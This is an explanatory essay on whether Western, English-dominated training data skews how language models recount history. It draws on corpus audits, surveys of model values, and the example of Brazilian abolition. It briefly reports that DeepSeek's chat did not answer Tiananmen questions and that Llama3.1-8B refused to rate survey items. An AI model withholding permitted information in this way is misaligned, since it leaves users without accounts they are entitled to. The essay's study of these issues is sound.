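# Western training data in US-trained language models: does it distort history and marginalise dissenting voices?

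## What is the claim, and what must be known to judge it?

A language model is a program trained to continue text. It answers a question by producing likely next words. ChatGPT (made by OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic), Copilot (Microsoft) and Grok (xAI) all run on such models, and all four companies are American. People ask them about wars, empires and revolutions, much as they would consult an encyclopedia. A model learns from a body of text, called its training corpus, which draws on websites, books, news archives and social media. Critics hold that this text is mostly Western and mostly English, and that the models therefore retell the past from a Western standpoint and leave out other accounts.

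### Who makes the claim

The fullest version of the claim comes from postcolonial scholars, who study how the hierarchies of colonial rule outlast the empires. McKenna and Tshuma (2026) argue it from South Africa in *Insidious by Design*, illustrating it with a small experiment on four chatbots. They reason that a model produces text that is probable given its training data, and that writers in the rich countries of the Global North produced most of that data, so the probable answer carries those writers' assumptions about what counts as progress or as an explanation. They call this "a continuation, by probabilistic means, of a long history of epistemic marginalisation", meaning a division of labour where Africa supplies the raw data and Europe and North America supply the theories. They place the bias "below the threshold of both obvious error and overt prejudice", so their case does not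 depend on wrong dates or invented battles. They argue that it harms students through what the answers leave out.

Guido Melo, a writer from Salvador in Brazil, makes a similar charge. In *My mother’s buried story* (2026), an essay for Africa Is a Country, he recalls the licuri palm, from whose small coconuts his mother's family made oil, milk and flour. The web has facts about the palm but nothing about its place in the life of his mother, who worked as an unpaid maid for a white family and still does not know her own age. Melo argues that Brazil's literature, universities and media had already marginalised such histories, and that tools built on Eurocentric, mostly English data now threaten to erase them on an industrial scale. He also complains that African American stories overwrite Afro-Brazilian ones, which complicates the word "Western". The two histories differ considerably. By his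 count, slavery lasted more than 350 years in Brazil and 246 in the United States, and Brazil had Palmares, a settlement of people who had escaped slavery, which he thinks was possibly the largest city in the country at the time.

A different argument often goes by the same name. Julian Posada, a Yale professor who studies the labour behind data, told Axios in *AI is ushering in a new era of colonialism* (2026) that textbooks wrongly treat colonialism as over. He was talking about colonialism's persistence, not claiming that training data distorts history. His book, *Platform Extractivism* (2026), is about the people, many of them in Venezuela, who produce and label data for AI companies through online platforms. He argues that these platforms extract value from them along lines of inequality that colonial rule created.

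Couldry and Mejias (2026), in *AI's Colonial Reckoning*, likewise use "data colonialism" to mean a worldwide seizure of assets and the mindset that excuses it. The historian Quinn Slobodian objects that the term works only as a loose metaphor and distracts from what is ordinary capitalism. Couldry and Mejias reply that capitalism still orders the world, and that they are tracing the colonial part of how it got here. This dispute is about who takes the data and who profits. A company could pay every writer and labeller well and still train on a mostly Western corpus, or it could take text without consent from every country equally. Extraction and skewed history therefore need separate evidence. In the Axios article, the person who connects AI with history is Michael Sherbert, an Algonquin of Pikwàkanagàn First Nation and a fellow at Queen's University, who says that the models' answers are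 "increasingly shaping how people understand themselves, culture, history, identity".

### How developers make a model, and where a lean could enter

Cultural skew is a systematic lean in a model's answers toward the values, knowledge or standpoint of some societies over others. The favoured societies are usually those psychologists call WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). Skew could enter at any stage of building a model, and some of it arises before the developer collects any data.

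The historian Lorna Waddington treats training data as an archive. In *The Presence of Absence* (2026), she says any archive depends on decisions about what was worth recording, what someone could digitise and which institutions seemed credible. A model inherits the gaps those decisions left. Collectors could not fill some gaps even if they tried. Axios notes that many Indigenous traditions are passed down orally, and Sherbert adds that some knowledge is kept private on purpose.

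Developers then assemble the corpus, choosing which sites and books to collect, in which languages, and which pages to filter out as low in quality. The language of a text is only a rough guide to its standpoint. *Computational Orientalism* (2026), a study of how models write about the Middle East, points out that Arabic text may already have absorbed Western frameworks, so a corpus in many languages can still hold few ways of explaining the world. It borrows a phrase from the historian Dipesh Chakrabarty, who called Europe the "silent referent" of historical writing, meaning the standard against which historians judge other peoples' pasts even when they don't mention it. English text can itself challenge Western frameworks, and anticolonial historians in India, Nigeria and the Caribbean have written a great deal of it. Later corpora also include text that earlier models wrote. *Position*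 (2026), a paper on communities whose languages have little digital text, predicts that this loop will enlarge the share of already dominant views with each generation of models.

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, teaches the model to predict the next word in its corpus. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word and receives a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually follows. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a corpus holds 100 passages on why slavery ended in Brazil, and that 90 credit a princess and 10 credit the people who ran away. The penalty is smallest when the model gives those two continuations probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, matching the corpus. But if the software that turns probabilities into text always takes the most likely continuation,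 every answer will credit the princess, though a tenth of the passages do not and the model can still produce the other account if a user asks for it.

In post-training, developers train the model further on chosen examples and on human or machine ratings, which shape how it answers, what it refuses and its tone. If the raters come from similar backgrounds, their tastes can enter the answers. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of what models handle poorly, links tuning on human feedback to a lean toward WEIRD populations, and toward liberal, educated and wealthy people in particular. Developers also write rules for models. *LLMs for Translation* (2025), a paper on historical documents, points to OpenAI's specification, updated in February 2025, which includes example responses to political questions. It also mentions news reports that the chat interface of DeepSeek,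 a Chinese model, did not answer questions about Tiananmen Square, which can happen even when the training data covers the subject.

Distortion can also enter at two points when someone uses the finished model. Retrieval gives the model documents, usually from a web search, to draw on as it answers, so the search engine's top results influence the account. The user's prompt can also slant the reply through its language, the name it uses for a war or a territory, and the kind of text it requests, since a commemorative speech and a fact-check call for different things.

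McKenna and Tshuma themselves cite a list by the computer scientists Harini Suresh and John Guttag of seven ways bias can enter a system. In two of them, the data records past injustice or under-represents some groups. The other five arise from how people label data, how a model lumps subgroups together, which patterns training favours, how developers test the model, and how people use it.

### One event, two true accounts

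A chronicle lists events in order, while a historical narrative selects among them, assigns causes and responsibility, and chooses whose actions and words to report. In *periodizing landscape change*, a lecture for his students, Cronon compares two 1979 books on the Dust Bowl, the drought and dust storms that hit the southern plains of the United States in the 1930s. Both books draw on the same materials and cover broadly the same events, but Paul Bonnifield describes resourceful people who stayed on the land and left the nation better fed, while Donald Worster describes a culture that set out to exploit the land for all it was worth and caused an ecological disaster.

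The end of slavery in Brazil can be treated the same way. The following account tells it from the palace's point of view, with details from Brown University Library's *4.3 Abolition*. Princess Isabel, ruling in place of her father, Emperor Pedro II, appointed a new cabinet, which got an abolition bill passed in seven days. She signed it on 13 May 1888. The two articles of the Golden Law, as Brazilians call it, abolished slavery and revoked everything to the contrary. People of all classes celebrated for three days, and a visitor from the United States marvelled that Brazil had done with flowers what had cost his own country so much blood.

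The story of Brazilian abolition starts earlier when told from the plantations. Enslaved men fought in the Paraguayan War of the 1860s, and officers who had seen them fight grew sceptical of slavery, according to Brown University Library's *4.2 Slavery and Abolition in the 19th Century*. Reform reached children in 1871 and the elderly in 1885, and its slow pace caused unrest. Enslaved people began to run away in significant numbers. The soldiers responsible for keeping order refused to stop them, according to an EBSCO reference article, and the planters reluctantly accepted the law of 1888.

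Every fact in both versions can be correct. The palace version includes the celebrations, attributes abolition to a decision at court, and describes enslaved people as receiving their freedom. In the plantation version, which includes the escapes, slavery ends because soldiers will no longer enforce it, and enslaved people take much of their freedom for themselves. Wilson Center's *Slavery in Brazil* gives a third account, presenting the law as the culmination of a long social and economic process, by the end of which most Brazilians supported abolition. Framing also changes an account on a smaller scale, through words, emphasis and order. For example, the same page could be headed "Isabel freed the slaves" or "Brazil's parliament gave way".

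In *Silencing the past* (1995), the anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot argued that any historical narrative is "a particular bundle of silences". He identified four moments at which silences enter history: when people make sources, when they gather sources into archives, when they make narratives, and when they later decide what was significant. Melo's mother, whose age no one can tell her, is missing from the first of these. Building a corpus resembles making an archive, and generating an answer resembles making a narrative. If Trouillot is right, a critic who shows that a model left something out has proved very little, because every textbook leaves things out. The critic has to show that the omissions run in one direction and name the standard of comparison, whether that is current scholarship, an encyclopedia or a Brazilian schoolbook.

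### False accounts and missing ones

A model can distort history by stating falsehoods or by emphasising some facts too much and others too little, and a test for falsehoods will usually miss uneven emphasis. Revisionism here means distorting or denying documented facts for political ends. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Kyshtym disaster of 1957, when a tank of nuclear waste exploded in the Soviet Urals and spread radiation over nearby villages. Soviet officials said nothing, or called it a small industrial accident. A model could repeat the official version as the truth, mention the accident but soften or omit the worst of it, or present the documented and official versions as if they had equal standing, which Ortu and colleagues call false balance. To score any of these answers, a tester needs a reference account to treat as factual.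 Choosing one is easy enough for Kyshtym, but it would be presumptuous for the question of why Brazil abolished slavery, because historians disagree about how much each cause mattered.

Historians' ordinary reinterpretation is different, though people often call it "revisionist" too. Trouillot used evidence already available in the material he studied to write a new account of a former slave who became a colonel in the Haitian Revolution. He restored a forgotten man to the story without denying any documented fact. If developers trained a model to resist every departure from the standard account, it would reject this kind of history, which the critics want more of. But training it to welcome every departure would make it accept the Soviet version of Kyshtym as well.

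Waddington's terms help separate missing material from other failures. Structural absence means that a body of knowledge does not appear in the answer. Governed suppression means that the system declines to handle the material. Representational distortion means that the system misrepresents knowledge that is present, and epistemic instability covers invented attributions and explanations that a user cannot rely on. Fact-checking can catch distortion, and users can at least see a refusal, but checking what an answer says does not reveal what it omits. An essay on African development may be accurate in every line and never mention Walter Rodney's 1972 argument that colonial extraction produced underdevelopment. Only a reader who already knows of Rodney will notice the omission, so researchers who want to measure absence must decide beforehand what an answer should include.

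### Whose dissent?

Dissenting voices are views that oppose a dominant account. In this debate the phrase often means people outside the West, such as the African theorists whom McKenna and Tshuma have in mind. It can also mean minorities and dissidents within any country, Western or not, such as Sherbert's Algonquin nation in Canada, Afro-Brazilians, and Chinese citizens who want to talk about Tiananmen. American conservatives who complain about chatbots usually mean people who disagree with a model's default political lean.

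These groups want different remedies. Adding the archives of Brazil's big newspapers to a corpus makes it less American but may add almost nothing about families like Melo's. Tuning a model to the typical opinion of each country has the same weakness. *The Shibboleth Effect* (2026), a study of how models' answers shift between languages, criticises cultural datasets that keep the majority's view and discard the minority's. A dissenting view in one place can also be state doctrine in another, as the official Soviet version of Kyshtym, a non-Western account, shows.

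### The claim in five links

The critics' charge is a chain, and researchers can test each link separately.

1. The data is skewed. Western, English-language text takes up more of the corpus than it should, by some stated baseline. World population, numbers of speakers and the output of the world's historians would each give a different baseline.
2. The models are skewed. Their answers lean toward Western values, or show better knowledge of Western societies. Post-training could remove a skew that the data put there, or add one that it did not. *The Shibboleth Effect* also warns against treating "Western models" as a single class, so this may be true of one company's model and false of another's.
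3. The models narrate history accordingly. This does not follow from a lean in values. A model might answer a questionnaire on family and religion like a Californian and still give a fair account of the partition of India.
4. Other views are lost. A Western default could leave the rival accounts one follow-up question away. Whether that counts as loss depends on whether the reader would know to ask.
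5. Readers are affected. They may doubt what they read, or check it elsewhere, or have learned the same lopsided story at school.

All five links could hold even if the training data contributed little, because raters, written rules or a search engine's rankings can produce the same answers. The remedy depends on the cause. Developers need different text if the corpus is responsible, but if post-training is responsible, more Portuguese or Swahili in pretraining might change little, and different raters might change a lot. The best test is to change the corpus and hold everything else fixed, which means repeating the largest stage of training. Comparing finished models from different countries is easier, but such models rarely differ only in their data. In *Computational Orientalism*, the model from Abu Dhabi, trained partly on Arabic text, was also the smaller of the two compared, so the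 study could not separate the effect of the data from the effect of size.

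## How Western is the text that models learn from?

Many developers take their web text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages maintained by a non-profit foundation. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) compares the languages of those pages with the languages people speak. English has 18.5% of the world's speakers and 42.1% of the pages. Arabic has 4.1% of the speakers and 0.7% of the pages, and Chinese is also well below its share. But German, Japanese and Russian all have more than their share, so "Western" describes the pattern only loosely. Wealth fits the pattern somewhat better, as the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026) notes that the languages of low- and middle-income countries are scarce online even when they have hundreds of millions of speakers.

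Developers do not train on the raw crawl. Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, is one of the few models with a published language breakdown, and its training corpus was 89.7% English. In *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, Takase and Honda (2026) estimated the language mix of the training data for newer models that anyone can download. They had each model write 100,000 passages with no prompt except the marker that opens a document, then counted the passages in each language. They assumed that the languages of this unprompted text would match the proportions in the training data.

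The first two columns of figures in the table come from Wilson and colleagues. The rest come from Takase and Honda, who do not list Arabic separately.

| Language | World speakers (%) | Common Crawl pages (%) | Llama 2, published (%) | Llama 3.1, estimated (%) | Gemma 3 (Google), estimated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 18.5 | 42.1 | 89.7 | 92.3 | 74.9 |
| Chinese | 14.3 | 5.6 | 0.1 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
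| Spanish | 6.8 | 4.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 6.2 |
| Arabic | 4.1 | 0.7 | – | – | – |
| French | 3.8 | 4.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Russian | 3.1 | 6.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| German | 1.6 | 5.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| Japanese | 1.5 | 5.6 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 1.1 |

To check the method, Takase and Honda ran it on Llama 2 and compared the result with Meta's published figures. The two rankings of languages agreed well, with a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80, where 1 means an identical order. This tested only the order of the languages, not the size of their shares, so the shares in the estimated columns could be fairly inaccurate.

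Developers outside the United States also rely on English. Qwen 3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, comes out at 73.4% English and 22.8% Chinese by the same method. Even LLM-jp-3, which a Japanese project built for Japanese, comes out at 63.4% English.

The published figures for models that the public cannot download are few and old. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) collect them in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*. English made up about 92.65% of the training data for OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, and nearly 90% for Anthropic's Claude 2, from 2023. Takase and Honda write that developers' technical reports, even for models anyone can download, describe how the company built its corpus but omit detailed statistics.

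People also disagree about how much of the web is in English. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) puts English on 49.5% of websites. *MECILDI V1 FIRST RUN ON TRANCO SERIES* (2026), from OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, reports that 22% of pages on the million most visited sites are in English, after adjusting for sites in several languages. The adjustment makes sense because a site that offers every page in twelve languages is one-twelfth English, but a simpler count may record the whole site as English. If 22% is close to right for the whole web, the share of English in Common Crawl is about twice that of the web it samples, though a million popular sites may not resemble the rest.

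Common Crawl accepts that it has too much English. In December 2024 it launched a project that invites speakers of other languages to submit web addresses. Thom Vaughan, an engineer at Common Crawl, later reported more than 4,700 new addresses from 67 people. The crawler can follow links from each address, so the project may add more pages than that. But Common Crawl's language detector recognises only 160 of the world's more than 7,000 languages.

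### From language to place

Even an accurate breakdown of texts by language does not show which countries they came from. In *AtlasNLP*, Nwatu, Amare and colleagues (2026) give the example of Spanish, which people speak in Spain and across much of Latin America, although datasets labelled "Spanish" often represent only some of those countries. They catalogued 13,462 datasets from published papers on language technology and found explicit evidence of a country in only 18.2% of them. The United States, China, India, the United Kingdom and Germany accounted for 36.4% of the links between datasets and countries, while 39 of the world's 197 countries had none. Researchers build such datasets to test or tune models, so the huge corpora used for pretraining may differ.

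The simplest clue to where Common Crawl's pages come from is the country code at the end of a web address. In 2026, European codes account for 29.70% of pages, Asian codes for 8.89%, South American codes for 2.97% and African codes for 0.61%. The Czech Republic's code alone accounts for 1.10%, more than all African codes combined. However, 44.95% of pages have addresses ending in .com or .net, which belong to no country. A Nigerian newspaper at a .com address is therefore not counted as African, and almost no American pages are counted as American, since all of North America's country codes together account for 1.59%.

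In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) tried to link web documents to countries, using the 30.9 billion documents in two public corpora, FineWeb and FineWeb-2. They searched each document's full address for signs of a country, such as a regional setting, and checked it against a table of about 1.3 million address patterns. They could label 25.61% of the documents, and a label means only that the address has some connection with a country. In a sample of their most confident labels, 41.4% matched the region declared in the page's own code. The largest group was English from Britain, with 1.33 billion documents, ahead of English from the United States. This ranking is probably an artefact, because British sites often use .uk and American sites rarely use .us.

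Despite those weaknesses, their main result is useful. They divided the placed text into 19 world regions and 14 kinds of cultural content, such as values, knowledge and social relations, and found at least 50 documents for each of the 266 combinations, so no region is absent. But 50 documents is a very low threshold in a corpus of billions, and the amounts varied between regions by more than a hundredfold. The labels for cultural content are also unreliable, since the automatic label matched the human coders' choice for only 22.4% of the topics they checked.

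Coverage is thinner for individual pairings of a language with a country, which Al Ghussin and colleagues call locales. The audit found 546 documents in Chichewa, Malawi's most widely spoken language, that were linked to Malawi. In 34% of the locales with enough text to analyse, more than half of the documents come from a single web domain. In 83 locales, every document comes from one domain, typically a multilingual portal or a site that mass-produces machine translations. The text a model learns from in such a locale may include nothing written by people who live there.

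A caption's language has some influence on which countries it mentions. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026), an audit of captions in image collections, found that English captions mention the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada too often and African and South American countries too rarely, while Japanese captions mention Japan most. Coverage is also linked to wealth, as it was for languages. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) found that how often captions mention a country closely follows its share of world economic output, with an average correlation of 0.78 across five collections.

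### Whose English describes the Caribbean?

An accident in the FineWeb-CLaR audit showed that the corpus covers some regions largely in English. Early versions of the audit used a sample with only about one-fiftieth of the English text, and the entire Caribbean fell below the 50-document threshold. When Al Ghussin and colleagues reran the analysis on the full corpus, the gap closed. English text connected with the affected regions grew by a factor of 46 to 56, while text in those regions' main non-English languages did not grow.

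How much that matters depends on who wrote the English text. English is the official language of Jamaica, Barbados and Trinidad, so an English page about them may well be local. Haitians mostly speak Creole, and Cubans speak Spanish. An English page connected with Haiti might come from a newspaper that Haitians publish in Miami, an aid agency or a cruise line, and its web address does not show which. A study of research datasets by Nwatu and colleagues offers a hint. It compared the countries described with the countries of the people describing them, and found that 39 of the 62 countries with enough data had most of their datasets made elsewhere.

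Some of this English comes from non-Western writers, and text in one language differs considerably from country to country. Al Ghussin and colleagues measured a distance of 0.071 between the topics of Indian and American English, while the distance between random halves of a single locale's text rarely exceeded 0.0019. Indian writers of English evidently cover different topics from American ones. Trouillot, who was Haitian, wrote his first book in Haitian Creole and *Silencing the past* in English, and both are Haitian accounts of history. But a mostly English corpus will favour historians who published in English or were translated into it, and the work of a scholar who wrote only in Creole is likely to enter the corpus through someone else's summary, if at all.

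### American English within English

Nayeem and Rafiei looked inside the English. They compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British forms, such as "color" and "colour", and counted both members of each pair in six public pretraining corpora. The American share is the count for the American form divided by the count for both forms:

$$P_{\text{American}} = \frac{f_{\text{American}}}{f_{\text{American}} + f_{\text{British}}}$$

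For spelling, the average American share ranged from 72.94% in Wikipedia to 86.81% in a corpus of books. For vocabulary it was lower, between 61.43% and 75.00%. A second method scored longer passages by measuring how much more common their two- to five-word phrases are in American books than in British ones. It distinguished American news from British news with 93.18% accuracy and put the American share of the six corpora between 72% and 80%.

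Post-training data also favours American English. Across 21 public post-training datasets, 76.17% of the matching forms were American, and the figure was 86.86% in the data that records people's preferences about safe answers. Nayeem and Rafiei also found that tokenizers, which cut text into pieces for a model, generally use fewer pieces for American forms. All ten models they tested were worse at predicting the British form than the American one in otherwise identical sentences. Given a neutral English prompt, models mostly wrote American English. Explicitly asking for British English reduced this tendency but did not reliably eliminate it.

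Whether three-quarters American is too much depends on the baseline. Nayeem and Rafiei test against an even split, but the United States has about five times as many people as Britain, and the corpora look unremarkable against that ratio. But British conventions are also standard in the schools and courts of India, Nigeria and many other former colonies, and the corpora lean heavily American if everyone who learned those conventions is counted.

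Spelling is also weak evidence of a writer's standpoint, since an American historian of slavery would write "labor" and a retired British colonial governor would write "labour". The study shows that American usage predominates at every stage, so American subjects and assumptions probably do too, but it did not measure them.

### Filters and duplicates

Before training, developers filter out crawled pages that are very short, look like spam, or are in a language that a detector cannot identify with confidence. Applying the same rule to everyone can still remove more of some people's writing than others'. For their topic analysis, Al Ghussin and colleagues kept only documents of at least 200 characters whose language the detector had identified with a confidence of 0.8 or more. Such a rule may exclude a page that mixes Hindi and English, as millions of people do in conversation, while standard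 English passes easily. Khanna and Li (2025), in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, argue that the industry's idea of high-quality text favours standard grammar over everyday varieties, and writing over speech.

Developers also remove duplicates so that a model does not learn one text hundreds of times. The effect on the mix of languages is hard to predict. In an invented example, a corpus has 1,000 documents, 600 of them in English. If 300 of the English documents are extra copies of news agency reports and 100 of the others are also duplicates, removing them leaves 300 documents in English and 300 in other languages, so English falls from 60% to 50%. But a small language whose web text is mostly one scripture posted on many sites could lose nearly all of it. A filter that removed machine-translated pages would improve a corpus but leave some of those 83 single-domain locales with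 no text.

### What never reached the web

The evidence so far concerns text that somebody put online. Trouillot's first two kinds of silence arise earlier, when people create sources and assemble archives, so counting web pages cannot detect them.

Colonial officials wrote down what they needed to govern, such as taxes, land claims and trials. The people they ruled appear in those papers mostly as taxpayers and defendants, in an official's words. What survives also depends on later decisions. In 1890, two years after abolition, Brazil's finance minister Rui Barbosa ordered the burning of his ministry's records of slavery, reportedly so that former owners could not use them to claim compensation. The text of the Golden Law, which abolished slavery, is easy to find, but the people who walked off the plantations left few papers, and the state tried to destroy some of what it had written about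 them. Brazil's own republican government gave this order, so Western powers did not cause every gap in the records of colonised peoples.

Khanna and Li, drawing on other scholars, say that commercial language technology still relies heavily on the translations and grammars that missionaries produced in the colonial era. For some languages, then, part of the available text is a European's translation of a European book. Adding it to a corpus raises that language's share of the data without adding any local accounts.

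Khanna and Li also compare how strong each of 7,613 languages is in daily life with how much of it exists online. Javanese has more than 69 million speakers but a minimal presence on the platforms that matter for training, while Icelandic, with about 320,000 speakers, has a disproportionately large one. They class 27% of languages as "Invisible Giants", meaning strong in daily life but nearly absent online. The name overstates the finding, because a language qualifies if its strength is above the median. Since most languages are small, it can do so with far fewer than the millions of speakers their summary describes. The gap between Javanese and Icelandic is still real, and Khanna and Li trace such gaps to colonial rule, which determined which languages got schools, printing presses and, much later, software.

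Oral history and undigitised print are missing for more practical reasons. Someone has to record and transcribe a spoken account before a model can learn from it. To digitise a provincial newspaper held on paper or microfilm, a library needs money for scanning, permission from the rights holder, and software that can read the typeface. Waddington calls the decisions that shaped the archive that models learn from "overwhelmingly Western and Anglophone", and adds that models repeat its omissions "in fluent prose that carries no trace of what has been left out".

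However, one of her own tests shows the limits of that explanation. In June 2025 she asked four leading models to explain effective forest management. All four left out Indigenous practice, and a newer model did the same in March 2026. Yet mainstream environmental scholarship documents Indigenous forestry extensively, and the models supplied the missing material when she asked about the omission, so it was presumably in their training data. The models left out the less probable answer, as with the minority account in the example of the princess. An answer that omits something is therefore poor evidence that the training data omits it too.

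### How much of the skew comes before the developer

Developers' selection of text appears to reduce the share of languages other than English more than the web and the crawler do. English accounts for 18.5% of speakers, 42.1% of crawled pages and 89.7% of Llama 2's corpus, so its share slightly more than doubles at each step. Other languages together account for 81.5% of speakers, 57.9% of pages and at most 10.3% of the corpus. The web and the crawler therefore removed less than a third of their share, and Meta's selection then removed more than four-fifths of what was left. If the estimate for Gemma 3 is about right, Google's selection removed more than half.

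For languages with plenty of text online, most of the shortage comes from the developer's choices. German makes up 5.7% of crawled pages but only 0.2% of Llama 2's corpus. Portuguese, the language of most writing about Brazil by Brazilians, makes up 2.3% of Takase and Honda's sample of the crawl and 0.1% of the corpus. Meta could have included far more of both using Common Crawl alone. Arabic, however, is already underrepresented in the crawl by a factor of six, so a developer who wanted a proportionate amount would have to weight it heavily or find text elsewhere. With only 546 documents in Chichewa, a developer would have hardly any text to weight.

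These calculations cover only language. Nobody can make similar ones for standpoint, because there is no count of all the accounts of Brazilian slavery that people held to compare with those that were written down and later reached the web. The loss must be large, and almost all of it must happen before any developer is involved. A company can decide to use more Portuguese text, but it cannot include the memories of a woman like Melo's mother until somebody has asked her for them and written them down.

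## Do models hold Western values, and can that be measured?

Training a model mostly on English text does not guarantee that it will hold Western values, so researchers have tested models directly. They usually give a model an opinion survey that people in many countries have already taken, then check whose answers are closest to the model's.

### The cultural map

Many of these studies use a map devised by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. Its data come from the World Values Survey, which has questioned national samples since 1981, and from a companion survey in Europe. A country's position depends on how respondents answer ten questions about how happy they are, whether most people can be trusted, whether more respect for authority would be good, whether they have signed a petition, how important God is, whether homosexuality and abortion are justifiable, how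 proud they are of their nationality, which national goals matter most, and which qualities children should learn at home.

A statistical method called principal component analysis reduces the ten answers to two numbers. It finds the weighted sum of the answers that captures as much of the variation between respondents as possible, then a second sum that is uncorrelated with it. On the horizontal axis, a respondent's score is

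$$x = 1.81 \sum_{i=1}^{10} w_i \, \frac{a_i - \mu_i}{s_i} + 0.38$$

where $a_i$ is the answer to question $i$, $\mu_i$ and $s_i$ are the average and standard deviation of everyone's answers to it, and $w_i$ is its weight. The constants 1.81 and 0.38 only match the result to the scale of the published map. The vertical axis has its own weights and constants. A country's point is the average of its respondents' scores.

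The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values such as tolerance, gender equality and having a say in decisions. The vertical axis runs from traditional values (religion, obedience, conventional family life) to secular ones. Sweden is at the top right and Jordan near the bottom left. The two axes together capture only 39% of the variation in the answers, so two countries can be close together on the map and still disagree sharply about an issue such as abortion.

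### Five GPT models among the Nordic countries

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) put language models on this map in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*. The final version, published in 2024, covers five models that OpenAI released between 2020 and 2024. They told each model to answer as "an average human being", asked it the ten questions in English, and weighted its answers in the same way as a human respondent's. They then repeated this with nine other descriptions, such as "a typical person" and "a world citizen", and averaged each model's results. They could not do this for GPT-3, which OpenAI had already withdrawn.

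GPT-4o landed 0.20 units from Finland on the map and 4.10 from Jordan. GPT-3.5 Turbo was closest to Sweden, GPT-4 to Australia and GPT-4 Turbo to the Netherlands. All five models leaned toward self-expression. They differed more on the secular axis, with no trend over time. These results are more striking because the models were told to answer as an average human being, and a model that did so would land near the middle of the map.

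Tao and colleagues offered three possible causes for the lean: the English prompts, a skewed training corpus, and the values of a development team based in the United States, but their experiment could not separate these causes. They also suggested that the human ratings OpenAI used to train GPT-3.5 Turbo may have pushed that model toward secular values.

A model's position on the map may also reflect how it was trained to sound. Respondents move toward self-expression when they say that they are happy, trust people or have signed a petition. A model has no life to assess and has never signed a petition, but if a developer trains it to sound cheerful and tolerant, it will move toward Sweden even if its corpus contains hardly any Swedish opinion.

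### How much of a model's position is noise?

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) repeated the exercise in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, with twelve models and a map of 88 countries. They asked each question with 30 prompts, writing each of the earlier study's ten descriptions in a neutral, a friendly and a combative tone. The friendly prompts included phrases like "We'd love to hear what you think", while the combative ones told the model to answer "directly and decisively". They also ran a single prompt ten times with different random seeds, because models choose partly at random among probable words.

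They then calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for each model on each question:

$$\text{NSR} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}} + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}}$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is the standard deviation of the answers across seeds, $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ is the standard deviation across the 30 prompts, and $\sigma_{\text{culture}}$ is the standard deviation of the models' average answers to that question. If $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is 0.3, $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ is 0.9 and $\sigma_{\text{culture}}$ is 1.0, the ratio is (0.3 + 0.9) / 1.0 = 1.2. The reading fails because the noise is larger than the differences the survey is supposed to detect.

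The ratio exceeded 1 on 49 of the 117 model-question pairs that could be scored (42%). The table shows each model's position with neutral prompts and how many of its readings failed. Higher numbers mean more self-expression or more secular values.

| Model | Built in | Self-expression | Secular | Failed readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | US | 3.66 | 0.18 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | US | 6.05 | −1.72 | 2 of 10 |
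| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | US | 1.28 | 0.39 | 1 of 10 |
| Gemma2-2B | US | 0.88 | 2.11 | 5 of 10 |
| Phi3-Mini | US | 3.00 | −1.16 | 5 of 10 |
| Llama3.1-8B | US | – | – | 4 of 8 |
| Mistral-7B | Europe | 3.66 | −1.51 | 4 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | China | 2.72 | 3.77 | 7 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | China | 1.81 | 3.96 | 0 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | China | 3.38 | −0.60 | 2 of 10 |
| Yi-6B | China | 3.28 | 0.53 | 9 of 10 |
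| AceGPT-7B | Saudi Arabia and China | – | – | 4 of 9 |

Two models could not be given a position because they refused to answer some questions. Llama3.1-8B refused to rate homosexuality or abortion in response to any of the 30 prompts. The other ten models were all on the self-expression side, which matches that part of the earlier finding.

The exact positions are much less certain. Changing the tone alone moved Mistral-7B by 2.41 units, which Nguyen and Ahmad compare to the distance between countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.11. They also note that GPT-4o landed close to where Tao and colleagues had found the GPT models, but this is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because a unit may not represent the same distance on both maps. Tao and colleagues scaled individual people's answers, while Nguyen and Ahmad scaled national averages, which vary less.

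The 42% figure depends partly on how the two kinds of noise are combined. Nguyen and Ahmad add them, which they describe as a conservative upper bound. If the two are independent, the usual method is to take the square root of the sum of their squares. The hypothetical reading above would then score 0.95 and pass.

A model with a failed reading can still have a cultural lean, because the ratio divides by the differences between models. If all twelve had given perfectly Swedish answers, those differences would be zero and every reading with any noise would fail, even though the lean would be obvious. A high ratio therefore means that a researcher cannot reliably say how one model differs from the others. It undermines the claim that GPT-4o is more Western than Mistral, for example, but weakens the claim that both lean the same way much less.

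A model can also have a low ratio when its answers are unstable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its rating of homosexuality in 25 of the 29 rewordings, but its ratio on that question was 0.57 because the changes were small compared with the very large differences between models.

### Chinese and Arabic models on the same map

Nguyen and Ahmad argue that their results count against a simple explanation from training data. They reason that if the corpus produced the Western cluster, models built for other populations should move toward those populations. The three Chinese-built Qwen models did not. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) found something similar in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, which scored how closely a model's answers to 144 survey questions matched those of each of 66 countries, with 1 as a perfect match. DeepSeek-R1, also Chinese, scored 0.897 with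 the United States, 0.817 with China and 0.786 with Egypt.

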